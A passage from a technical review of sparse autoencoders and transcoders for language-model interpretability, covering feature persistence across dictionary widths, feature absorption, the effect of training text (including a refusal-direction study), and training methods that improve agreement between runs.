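*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* supports a more optimistic view of larger dictionaries. It assumes that a model's vectors are sparse combinations of a fixed set of true features. With further assumptions, it proves that a dictionary too small to hold all of these features still recovers the most common ones if it is close to optimal and has the right sparsity. A wider dictionary should keep those features and add rarer ones.

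The researchers tested this on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, so the results do not directly describe the token-by-token activations inside a language model. They trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, and called a direction persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE.

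At a width of 4,096, a direction counted as persistent if it matched in five wider SAEs. By this measure, 72.6% of directions persisted for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching features by the correlation of their activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Some of the loss is probably unrelated to width, since 13% of the features at width 4,096 are lost when only the seed changes. That 13% is about half of the 27% of Gemini directions that did not persist through five comparisons.

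These results are compatible with those of Leask and colleagues, who started from the wider SAE and asked how many of its features were new, because most features of a narrow SAE can persist in a wider one even when a large share of the wider SAE's features have no counterpart in the narrow one.

Wider SAEs also separated some meanings that narrower ones had mixed. In the Gemini SAE of width 4,096, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The SAE of width 131,072 had a separate feature for each.

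However, a feature whose decoder vector persists in a larger dictionary may not fire on the same inputs. If the larger dictionary adds more specific features, a general feature can keep its direction but stop firing on inputs where one of them fires instead.

### Why a general feature goes silent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and showed that the sparsity penalty causes it. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by a unit vector $p$ and "lion" by a perpendicular unit vector $c$. Most words that start with L carry only $p$, while the word "lion" carries $p+c$. An SAE has two ways to reconstruct all of these words exactly.

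| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decoder vector of the L feature | $p$ | $p$ |
| Decoder vector of the lion feature | $c$ | $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ |
| Activation of the L feature on "lion" | 1 | 0 |
| Activation of the lion feature on "lion" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation on "lion" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active features on "lion" | 2 | 1 |

On other L-words, the L feature still fires with activation 1 and the lion feature does not fire. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty without adding any error. It requires the L feature to have the encoder vector $p-c$, whose dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p+c$.

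Training does not have to find this solution in one jump. Chanin and colleagues consider a range of intermediate solutions, in which the lion feature's decoder vector points along $c+\delta p$ and the L feature fires on "lion" with activation $1-\delta$. All of them reconstruct the words exactly. If the decoder vectors must have length one, the total activation on "lion" is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

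which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. (Chanin and colleagues don't fix the length of the decoder vector, so in their proof the total falls from 2 to 1.) Every small step towards absorption reduces the penalty.

A narrow SAE with no lion feature has to use the L feature on "lion" to reconstruct the $p$ part of the word. Training favors turning the L feature off on "lion" only when the dictionary is wide enough to include a feature for the word itself. As the dictionary widens further, the L feature can stop firing on more words for the same reason.

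Unlike a harmless split, absorption makes features easy to misread. Someone who sees the L feature fire on "lake", "letter" and "lamp" would reasonably conclude that it detects words starting with L, because those examples don't show that it misses "lion". The lion feature looks like a detector for one word, but it also carries information about spelling. The Einstein feature may have absorbed some of the direction for words starting with E, which would explain its capital-E part.

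Absorption also affects comparisons between runs. Suppose one run absorbs the L direction into a feature for "lion" and another absorbs it into a feature for "lamp". Let the word vectors $c_1$ and $c_2$ be perpendicular to each other and to $p$. The two L features have identical decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors are $p-c_1$ and $p-c_2$, which have a cosine of only 0.5. The L feature is therefore shared under a rule that compares only decoders, but an orphan under the double rule of Paulo and Belrose. This may be one reason the double rule finds less agreement between seeds.

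#### Absorption in data with known features

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data with four perpendicular true features. The general feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the other three in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made one rare feature occur only when the general one did. The SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair but still recovered the two independent features correctly.

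In that experiment, every feature always had the same strength. When the strength of the general feature varied, the SAE absorbed it only partly. With both features present at strength 1, the SAE's specific feature fired at 1.27 and its general one at 0.22, which fits the intermediate solution with $\delta$ at about 0.78. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the SAE's feature for it did not fire.

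Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. On samples with both features, the SAE's general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a slightly larger set of true features also showed clear absorption, even though it has no L1 penalty.

### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the concept because it is easy to check on any token. They gave the model prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose letter was missing, and recorded the residual stream at that last word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates words starting with that letter from all others. They compared the probes with the features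 of Gemma Scope SAEs of widths 16,384 and 65,536.

No SAE had features that identified first letters as well as the probes did. When L0, the number of active features per token, was low, letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words. At high L0, they missed fewer words but often fired on words that start with other letters.

At layer 3, an SAE of width 16,384 with an L0 of 59 had a feature that fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired there instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the S feature's cosine. But it fired on "short" about five times as strongly as the S feature does when active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

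To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score dropped relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they took the S direction out of that feature's decoder vector, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the S direction absorbed into the "short" feature to identify the word's first letter.

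#### Measuring how often it happens

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first had to rule out ordinary splitting. For example, at layer 0, one SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and with an uppercase "L". Using both features identified L-words much better than using either alone, so they treated both as letter features. They added another feature only if it clearly improved the classification.

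Next, they collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter features activated. Such a word counted as a case of absorption if removing one feature had a much larger effect than removing any other, and if that feature's decoder vector pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. For each letter, the absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly. If the probe correctly classified 1,000 words starting with S and 40 of them met the conditions, the rate would be 4%.

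The measured absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active features, although it varied widely between letters. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs. In a separate test, they switched off the feature for a word's true first letter and switched on the feature for another letter. This changed the model's answer more reliably with SAEs of width 16,384 than with SAEs of width 65,536, which fits the higher absorption rate in wider SAEs.

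The rate is probably an underestimate. It excludes cases in which the letter feature still fires weakly, as it did in the synthetic data, and cases in which several features share the absorbed direction. It also covers only one kind of concept, spelling, which may be especially prone to absorption because every word has a first letter, so any feature for a particular word could absorb that letter's direction.

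### Do general features come back in even wider dictionaries?

According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a general feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough. The researchers found an example in the Gemini SAEs, a feature for inputs that begin with "a". The table shows how often this feature fired on inputs with each of four two-letter beginnings.

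| SAE width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, the SAE also had features for "ab", "ap" and "as", but the researchers list none for "ah". The general feature mostly stopped firing on the three beginnings that had a specific feature, and only on those, as absorption predicts. The decoder vectors of the three specific features contained part of the general feature's direction. At a width of 131,072, the SAE had specific features for all four beginnings, and the general feature again fired on nearly all of these inputs.

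The general feature's decoder vector pointed in mostly the same direction at all three widths. A comparison of decoder vectors would probably count the feature as persistent, even though at the middle width it did not activate on most inputs starting with "ab", "ap" or "as".

However, the researchers also increased $k$ with width, in steps from 32 for the narrowest SAEs to 128 for the widest. When they used the larger $k$ at the smaller widths too, the general feature no longer disappeared at middle widths. They conclude that overly strict sparsity may be the main cause of the loss. This agrees with the first-letter experiments, where absorption was more common in SAEs with fewer active features. The drawback for circuit analysis is that a larger $k$ gives every circuit more nodes.

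The theory also assumes that a specific feature can be stronger than the general one on some inputs, which makes absorption less beneficial. Suppose "lion" is present at strength 1 but "starts with L" only at strength 0.5. A lion feature that has fully absorbed the L direction then writes twice as much of $p$ as it should, and the L feature can't subtract the excess because its activation is never negative. Absorption therefore increases the reconstruction error in this example, whereas it adds none in the proof of Chanin and colleagues. The synthetic experiment with varying strengths lies between these cases and still produced partial absorption. It is an open question how often specific features are stronger than general ones in a real language model.

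The broader test on embedding models supports the prediction. It measured how well single features identified known categories at several levels of detail, using prefixes, places and biological species. Average performance at every level was best at width 65,536 or 131,072. The widest Gemini SAE also had chains of increasingly specific features, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, so its general features had not all disappeared. But these SAEs also had the largest $k$, and the result may not apply to SAEs that read individual tokens inside a language model.

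### What Matryoshka training changes

Another way to protect general features is to train the first part of a dictionary to work without the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues proposed this for SAEs in 2025. In their Matryoshka SAEs, each smaller dictionary is contained in the next. The loss includes the reconstruction error of the smaller dictionaries, so their features can't depend on the more specific ones that come later.

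The lion example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smaller dictionary contains the L feature but not the lion feature. If the L feature fires on "lion", the smaller dictionary reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, for a squared error of 1. If the L feature does not fire, it reconstructs nothing, for a squared error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the smaller dictionary's squared error, while it lowers the full dictionary's loss by only $0.59\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. If the two dictionaries' losses have equal weight, absorption reduces the total loss only when $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

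This protection applies only if the specific feature comes later than the general one. If the smallest dictionary contains both, the training objective favors absorption, just as it does in ordinary training.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used this method for the transcoder on Qwen 3 4B that detected pairs of words better than an ordinary TopK transcoder. For each training example, they picked a random size between 20,480 and 262,144 features and applied TopK to only the first features up to that size. Even the smallest dictionary was wider than the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption, so it could still contain many general features along with the specific features that absorb them. The better detection of word pairs does not show that absorption fell, because a feature for a word pair is itself very specific.

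Protecting general features requires more active features. A Matryoshka dictionary uses two features on "lion", where a dictionary with absorption uses one. With a fixed $k$, that leaves fewer features to represent everything else about the token, so the full dictionary's reconstruction should be somewhat less accurate.

Later features also get less training. Shabalin and Piotrowski drew the sizes from a log-uniform distribution, which favours small ones. The chance that a training example includes the feature at position $j$ (for $j$ of at least 20,480) is

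$$\frac{\ln(262{,}144/j)}{\ln(262{,}144/20{,}480)}.$$

This is 27% for the feature halfway through the dictionary and lower for later ones. Matryoshka training may therefore leave the specific features in the second half of a dictionary less well trained, and perhaps less stable, than the general ones.

### Do transcoders split and absorb features?

The incentive behind absorption should also exist in transcoders. Suppose an MLP adds one vector to its output for every word starting with L and a second, perpendicular vector for "lion". By the same calculation as for an SAE, a transcoder can reduce its total activation by combining the two vectors in a lion feature and keeping the L feature off on that word.

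In a transcoder, absorption would also change the circuit. If the L feature's encoder vector is $p-c$, an earlier feature that writes $c$ into the residual stream is connected to it by an edge of weight $c\cdot(p-c)=-1$. The circuit would then show "lion" suppressing "starts with L", even if the MLP computes no such suppression. A transcoder from another run that absorbed a different word would not have this edge.

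Shabalin and Piotrowski write that splitting and absorption do not appear in their transcoders by default, although some changes to the training method can induce both. Their comparison with the MLP's neurons gives some support for the claim about splitting. Widening their TopK transcoders for Gemma 3 4B from 32,000 to 256,000 features raised the share of matched neurons from 78% to 93%, but the share then stayed level up to a million features.

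Wider transcoders do not seem to split neurons the way wider SAEs split the base64 feature, because the number of features per neuron apparently does not keep growing with width. The number of neuron features even fell between the two largest widths. In the sparser of Google's transcoders for the same model, a matched neuron had a median of 2 matching features and a mean of 2.5. Even without splitting, a neuron should have two, one for each sign of its activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the excess over two to an occasional second copy.

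Two public transcoders for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B show a similar slowdown at a slightly looser threshold of 0.6. The smaller, with about 32,000 features, had 13,000 neuron features, and the other, four times as wide, had 21,000. Most of the added features were therefore of other kinds, and the neuron features' share of all activations fell from 65% to 59%.

Some of that extra width may not be useful. In a JumpReLU transcoder with a million features on Gemma's layer 22, every neuron feature remained active, but training had shrunk the decoder vectors of 66% of the other features to less than a tenth of unit length. In the TopK transcoder of the same width, nearly all features still fired. So whether a very wide transcoder uses its capacity for specific features or leaves much of it unused depends on how it is trained.

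These counts can miss some forms of splitting. Suppose a neuron responds to a word in many contexts and the transcoder has one feature for each context. Each feature's encoder vector would combine the neuron's input direction with a direction for the context. If the two parts are perpendicular and equally long, the encoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neuron's input direction, just above the 0.7 threshold. If the context part is slightly longer, the feature falls below the threshold and the counts miss the split. The counts also give little information about features that do not resemble neurons, which make up most of a wide transcoder.

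The evidence against absorption is even weaker. Neuron features usually fire less often than their neurons, as they would if more specific features fired instead on many of the neurons' inputs. But even without absorption, sparsity would keep neuron features from firing on many of the inputs that activate their neurons weakly, so the lower rate does not show whether absorption occurred.

The absorption rate of Chanin and colleagues is not a reliable test for absorption in transcoders, because they designed it for SAEs on the residual stream. Much of the information about a word's first letter is already in the residual stream before a given MLP runs. Removing a transcoder feature takes away only that MLP's contribution, so the model may still name the letter correctly even if the feature has absorbed the letter direction, and the metric would then miss the absorption. The metric also stops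 working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer.

Chanin and colleagues suggest a variant that does not remove features. It measures what fraction of the activation's component along the probe direction comes from a possible absorbing feature. This would work at any layer, and also on an MLP's output. But if the MLP's output contains little first-letter information, the total is close to zero and the fraction is not informative. The variant also can't show that the model uses this component.

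For transcoders, the MLP's own neurons would be a better reference than a spelling probe. Researchers could take the tokens on which a neuron is strongly active but its matching feature is inactive, and check whether another active feature writes in the direction of the neuron's output vector. This would test for absorption in the layer's own computation, and they could repeat it at every dictionary size because the neurons stay the same.

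## How much do the features depend on the training text?

The training text probably affects an SAE's features more than the seed does. In one small comparison on GPT-2, two SAEs with different seeds shared about 55% of their features, while SAEs trained on different texts shared between 6% and 29%. That comparison changed which texts the SAEs read, but "different data" can also mean a different order of texts or a different number of tokens.

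The order of the training texts has received the least attention, since the seed studies of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues kept it fixed. Order could matter because early updates influence which feature comes to represent which pattern. Isolating its effect would require starting two runs from the same weights and training them on the same texts in different orders, which none of the studies discussed here does. When the seed sets both the starting weights and the order, comparing seeds mixes the two effects.

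Training on more tokens makes features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations from FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, with a reference run on 500 million, using the double rule for encoder and decoder. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features also found in the reference run was 2% at 5 million activations and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. The smaller runs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference run, so good reconstruction on a small corpus does not show that the features would stay the same with more data.

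A change of seed probably didn't cause this disagreement. In two of the three pairs of matched ReLU features that Ghosh and colleagues show, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. The short runs may also have made fewer updates, so the comparison may not separate the effect of less text from that of less training.

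### Why rare subjects get few features

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training reduces the average error over all tokens. Suppose that domain $m$ supplies a share $p_m$ of the training tokens, and that a possible feature would fire on a fraction $f_m$ of that domain's tokens and reduce the squared error by $g_m$ each time. The feature then lowers the average error by

$$\sum_m p_m f_m g_m.$$

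For example, suppose chatbot conversations make up 0.1% of the text, and a feature for harmful requests would fire on 1% of their tokens, or one token in 100,000 overall. Suppose also that a feature for court citations would fire on one token in 10,000, and that each feature reduces the error by the same amount whenever it fires. The citation feature would then lower the average error ten times as much, so a dictionary with room for only one of them would have a lower loss with the citation feature. If conversations made up half of the text, the harmful-request feature would fire on one token in 200 and lower the average error 500 times as much as before.

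The training text also affects which features an SAE can separate. If three perpendicular directions in a model are always active together and at equal strength in the training text, one feature along their sum reconstructs them as well as three separate features do. An SAE trained on text where the three directions occur separately would need a feature for each, and none of these would match the combined feature.

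Very narrow training text may have another drawback, more feature splitting. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses, without measuring it, that a dictionary trained on only a few concepts would use its spare features for niche combinations of them.

### Web text and chat text

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, give a clear example of a concept that an SAE largely misses because of its training text. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle of the residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used the Pile for one SAE and LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots, for the other. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, and they put both texts into the model's chat format.

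| Training text | Test text | Active features per token | Explained variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% |

On unfamiliar text, each SAE used more features and explained less. The loss was modest, about six percentage points, but an average over all tokens can stay high despite a large failure on a rare concept. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Earlier researchers had linked this direction to the model's refusals.

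The researchers tried to rebuild the direction from a few decoder vectors of each SAE. One feature from the chat SAE reconstructed it better than 32 from the Pile SAE. The chat feature that contributed most fired at the end of harmful requests. The Pile feature that contributed most fired on markers of the chat format, often at the end of an assistant's reply, and had no clear connection to refusal. The researchers think this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions, so a feature for such instructions would do little to lower the average error.

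The relevance of the text mattered more than its quantity. An SAE trained on only the users' side of the conversations, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE. For this concept, the choice of text made more difference than the choice of model. The researchers trained SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training, and the one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile.

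Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so they could not measure how much a new seed would have changed the results. They also did not count how many features the SAEs shared.

### Text compared with seed, sparsity and width

The GPT-2 comparison does count matching features. It comes from a forum post, not a peer-reviewed paper. The author trained 73 SAEs, and the comparisons here use the residual stream at layer 8. The author matched decoder vectors by the best-cosine rule, with the usual threshold of 0.7. The seed figures in the table are for the largest dictionaries, which had 12,288 features.

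| What differed between the two SAEs | Features matched |
|---|---:|
| Training text | 6–29% |
| Number of active features (16, 32 or 64) | 33–56% |
| Sparsity method (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 43–60% |
| Seed | 55–56% |
| Width, looking for the smaller SAE's features in the larger | 73–89% |
| Width, looking for the larger SAE's features in the smaller | 22–47% |

The author concludes that the training text had the strongest effect. Only the last row has similarly low figures, partly because a small dictionary cannot contain a separate counterpart for every feature of a large one.

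The lowest overlap, 6%, was between TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by language models, and RedPajama, an open collection of mostly web text. The highest was 29%, between RedPajama and the Pile, which are both broad collections. Even that was only about half the overlap between SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds. The SAEs trained on different texts appear to have shared a seed, which should have made them more alike, so changing both text and seed would probably lower the overlap further.

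The size of the effect is uncertain. The study covers one small model, with apparently only one pair of SAEs for each pair of texts. Training may also have been too short for the features to settle, since the author reports that only about 70% of them matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens. The SAEs also reconstructed one another's texts reasonably well despite having few features in common, so they may partly describe the same activations in different ways.

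### Training on text from the model itself

The model's own output might be a better source of training text if unfamiliar text is part of the problem. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only the start-of-document token and sampled roughly 100 million tokens from most models. They trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text and two more on each of several other datasets. To count shared features, they matched decoder vectors using the Hungarian algorithm with a threshold of 0.7.

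The first comparison was between text generated by the model and three collections of instructions and answers, which Pythia had not been trained to handle. For Pythia 2.8B, the two seeds shared 29% of features on the model's own text, 22% on two of the collections and 13% on the third, FLAN. For Pythia 1.4B, they shared 71% on the model's own text and on each of the first two collections, and 61% on FLAN. The model's own text therefore had a clear advantage over all three collections only for Pythia 2.8B.

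Cho and colleagues also swapped the generated texts, training each model's SAEs on text written by the other model. The overlap fell from 29% to 23% for Pythia 2.8B and from 71% to 69% for Pythia 1.4B. Both changes are consistent with the idea that text unlike the model's own makes SAEs less stable, although the second is small.

Against ordinary web text, however, the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Own text | The Pile | FineWeb |
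|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.2% | 57.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1% | 10.7% | 9.4% |

The Pile gave a higher overlap than the model's own text for every model, though sometimes only slightly. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already familiar to these models and more varied than their samples. Across Gemma's samples, the first tokens after the start marker covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary.

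The overlap varied much more between models than between these texts. Model size could explain this, but so could the learning rate, which was 0.0002 for the Llama model with one billion parameters and 0.00006 for the one with eight billion. Over a similar number of tokens, a lower learning rate could leave the features closer to their random initialization.

Generated text did have other advantages. SAEs trained on it gave better results in 12 of 18 tests of how well a simple classifier could use their output. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", Cho and colleagues' term for features that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. The researchers did not examine what individual features meant, so some of them might represent something real that is present in any sequence, such as a token's position.

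These stability figures measure something different from the GPT-2 comparison. Both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text, so a high overlap would show that training on that text gives reproducible features, but not that another text would give the same ones. Self-generated text also makes models harder to compare, because each model's dictionary would be trained on a different corpus.

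### Public transcoders and their training text

No published study appears to have trained transcoders on two different mixes of text, so the effect on their features has to be inferred from SAEs. Transcoder training, like SAE training, minimizes an average error over tokens, so subjects that are rare in the text should again get few features. Features that copy MLP neurons probably depend less on the text, because a neuron's input and output vectors are not affected by the text used to train the transcoder. These features should reappear in a transcoder trained on different text, as long as that text activates their neurons often enough.

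Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder features for specific word pairs, such as "prime factors", that no single neuron detected. A transcoder trained on text that seldom contains a given pair would be unlikely to learn a feature for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the seed and width but not the training corpus, and most of their data was in English.

Published transcoders can be trained on very different data. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) trained TopK transcoders for the instruction-tuned model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10 billion tokens of web text from RedPajama-V2. Hosokawa and colleagues used 60 million tokens from the Heart Cell Atlas for a version of Pythia-410M adapted to predict cell types. Suppose their transcoder has a gene feature that a web-trained transcoder for ordinary Pythia-410M lacks. The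 adapted model may have learned something new, or the web text may have mentioned genes too rarely for the second transcoder to learn a feature that the ordinary model could support.

The same problem can arise with two chat models. If one model's transcoder was trained on conversations and has a feature for harmful requests, while the other's was trained on web text and has no such feature, the second model may still represent harmful requests. The Qwen experiment showed that an SAE can miss most of a concept that is present in the model's activations.

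Web text can still be good enough training data for some purposes. Zhao and colleagues used their transcoders to build graphs of the model's reasoning, then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from each graph's general properties, such as the number of active features. On arithmetic problems, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. It did not depend on the transcoder having a feature for any particular concept, though, so this result does not help interpret concepts for which the transcoder has no feature.

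To investigate a missing feature, one can run text rich in the concept through the model and measure the transcoder's error on that text. If the error is unusually high compared with similar text without the concept, that would suggest the MLP computes something the dictionary lacks. A normal error is harder to interpret, because several other features may represent the concept together, or the MLP at that layer may not process it. Training both transcoders on the same text, with enough examples of the concept, would rule out a difference in training text as the cause.

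## Can training be changed so that separate runs agree?

Researchers have proposed several changes to training that make separate runs agree more often. Most are for SAEs, but one pulls a transcoder's features towards the MLP's neurons. Higher agreement is informative only if the data caused it. A shared starting point or a strong constraint can make two dictionaries look alike even when they learned little in common.

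### A standard score for agreement

Song and colleagues want people who design or publish SAEs to report how well separate runs agree, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They point out that common techniques, such as removing a feature or steering a model with it, assume that the feature is not an accident of one run. Agreement can also settle choices that reconstruction error cannot, such as the value of $k$ in a TopK SAE. Raising $k$ always lowers the error, but Song and colleagues found that agreement falls when $k$ is too small or too large.

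Their score is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $F$ features with decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac1F\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_{\pi(i)}\|},$$

where $\pi$ pairs each feature of one dictionary with a different feature of the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. A score of 1 means that the decoder vectors are the same apart from their order, length and sign. If two dictionaries have two features each and the best pairing has cosines of 0.96 and 0.6, the PW-MCC is 0.78, although one of the pairs is below the usual threshold of 0.7.

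Song and colleagues compared the PW-MCC of seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 16,384 features, 500 million training tokens and three seeds. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80, although other researchers had found ReLU SAEs more stable on GPT-2. For each type, they tried many settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is what a carefully tuned SAE can reach rather than a typical score. It also isn't comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because PW-MCC has no threshold and doesn't use the encoder.

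The score tracks how similar matched features appear to be in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model write explanations for matched features and rate the similarity of each pair of explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up 83% of the total, averaged 8.3. Pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

Checking whether runs agree takes at least one extra training run, and Song and colleagues say that two or three runs give a stable estimate. One comparison of dictionaries with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. Song and colleagues ask less of someone who uses an SAE for a single analysis, but they would list a missing check as a limitation.

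### A consistent dictionary can still be wrong

A training method that ignored the data and always returned the same vectors would have a perfect PW-MCC. Song and colleagues accept this and say that agreement cannot replace tests of faithfulness, which check whether a dictionary describes what the model does. They still argue that PW-MCC is a practical lower bound on how well an SAE has recovered the true features, because it behaved that way in their synthetic experiments.

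The bound can fail under feature absorption. Suppose two runs both absorb "starts with L" ($p$) into the feature for "lion" ($c$), so each has the decoder vectors $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$. The PW-MCC between the runs is 1, but their average cosine with the true features is only 0.85, because the second vector has a cosine of 0.71 with $c$. The sparsity penalty pushes every run toward absorption, so separate runs could realistically make the same mistake.

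Song and colleagues also warn that rewarding agreement could favour common patterns over rare but important ones, such as features for languages with little training text. In another of their synthetic experiments, the data had ten groups of 80 true features each, with group frequencies in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the SAE had only 80 features in total. The number of SAE features representing a group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34, which works out to about 36 features for the most common group and fewer than two for the rarest. Different runs can easily represent different features from the rarest group, and a training method can make the runs agree on which ones to represent without the SAE learning the others.

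### Restricting the directions a feature can take

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel and colleagues, 2025) ties each decoder vector to archetypes, which are reference points derived from the data. This reduces instability because it limits the directions each run can learn. Song and colleagues note that the restriction may also limit what the dictionary can represent.

In the lion example, suppose a strict version of the rule allows only weighted averages of real activation vectors. Since $c$ occurs only together with $p$, every average that includes some $c$ includes at least as much $p$, so no decoder vector can point along $c$ alone. The nearest permitted direction is $p+c$, which is the absorbed lion feature. Separate runs would agree on it, but only because the rule excludes the true feature. A looser rule could allow small departures from the averages, but the runs could then differ more. Runs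 could also agree because they share archetypes, so a fair test would derive the archetypes separately for each run.

In *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), Wang and colleagues put the features in a fixed order and train increasingly long initial portions of the list to reconstruct the activation, a nested scheme like Matryoshka training. Gerasimov and colleagues say this removes ambiguity about feature order and improves consistency. Fixing the order cannot by itself raise the overlap between runs, because matching already ignores order, so the nested training must also affect which directions the SAE learns.

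A small example shows how it can do this. Suppose activations spread around zero in a plane, with a variance of 4 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1), and let the features take negative values for simplicity. Any two different directions can reconstruct the plane exactly, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer one pair. If the first direction also has to reconstruct the data alone, at an angle $\theta$ from (1, 0), its average squared error is

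$$4\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta = 1+3\sin^2\theta.$$

The error is smallest at $\theta=0$, so every run should learn (1, 0) first. But if both variances were 1, the error would be 1 at every angle and the first direction would remain arbitrary. Ordering should therefore help most when features differ clearly in how much they contribute. It should help less with rare features, because many of them contribute similarly small amounts.

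Chen and colleagues' training method controls how often features fire. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, it gives groups of features different target frequencies and adjusts their encoder biases to match, which also improves consistency. This reserves part of the dictionary for rare features, but the researcher has to choose the targets without knowing the true frequencies.

### Combining several runs

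Marks and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2024, mutual feature regularization, which trains SAEs side by side and pushes their features to align. Song and colleagues object in the 2025 version of their paper that this treats the effect and not its causes. Agreement between those SAEs also can't be used as evidence that their features are more reproducible, because it is now part of the training objective. Testing that would require a comparison with SAEs trained separately.

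Gadgil and colleagues combine SAEs after or during training, in two ways. Bagging trains $M$ SAEs from different seeds and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to one large SAE containing all their features. Boosting trains them one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones left. Bagging makes it less likely that a feature is missing altogether. If a feature appears in any one run with probability $p$, it appears in at least one of $M$ runs with probability

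$$1-(1-p)^M.$$

If a single run finds a feature with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of eight runs finds it is over 99.9% for $p=0.6$ and 34% for $p=0.05$. But combining eight SAEs with 64 active features each gives 512 active features per token, and a stable feature appears as about eight near-copies. A circuit built from this ensemble would split a single edge among the copies.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoid duplicate features by pooling the decoder vectors of several GPT-2 SAEs and dropping any vector whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool is at least 0.7. They then estimate how often each remaining feature reappears across runs, initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible features, and train it briefly.

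A rough calculation suggests why the pool has enough good features. A single SAE in their main setting has about 8,500 stable features and 6,200 intermediate ones. The intermediate features reappear in roughly six runs out of ten, so there must be at least $6{,}200/0.6$, or about 10,000, of them across many runs. Together with the stable features, that is more than the 16,384 needed, so the new SAE can leave out the unstable features entirely.

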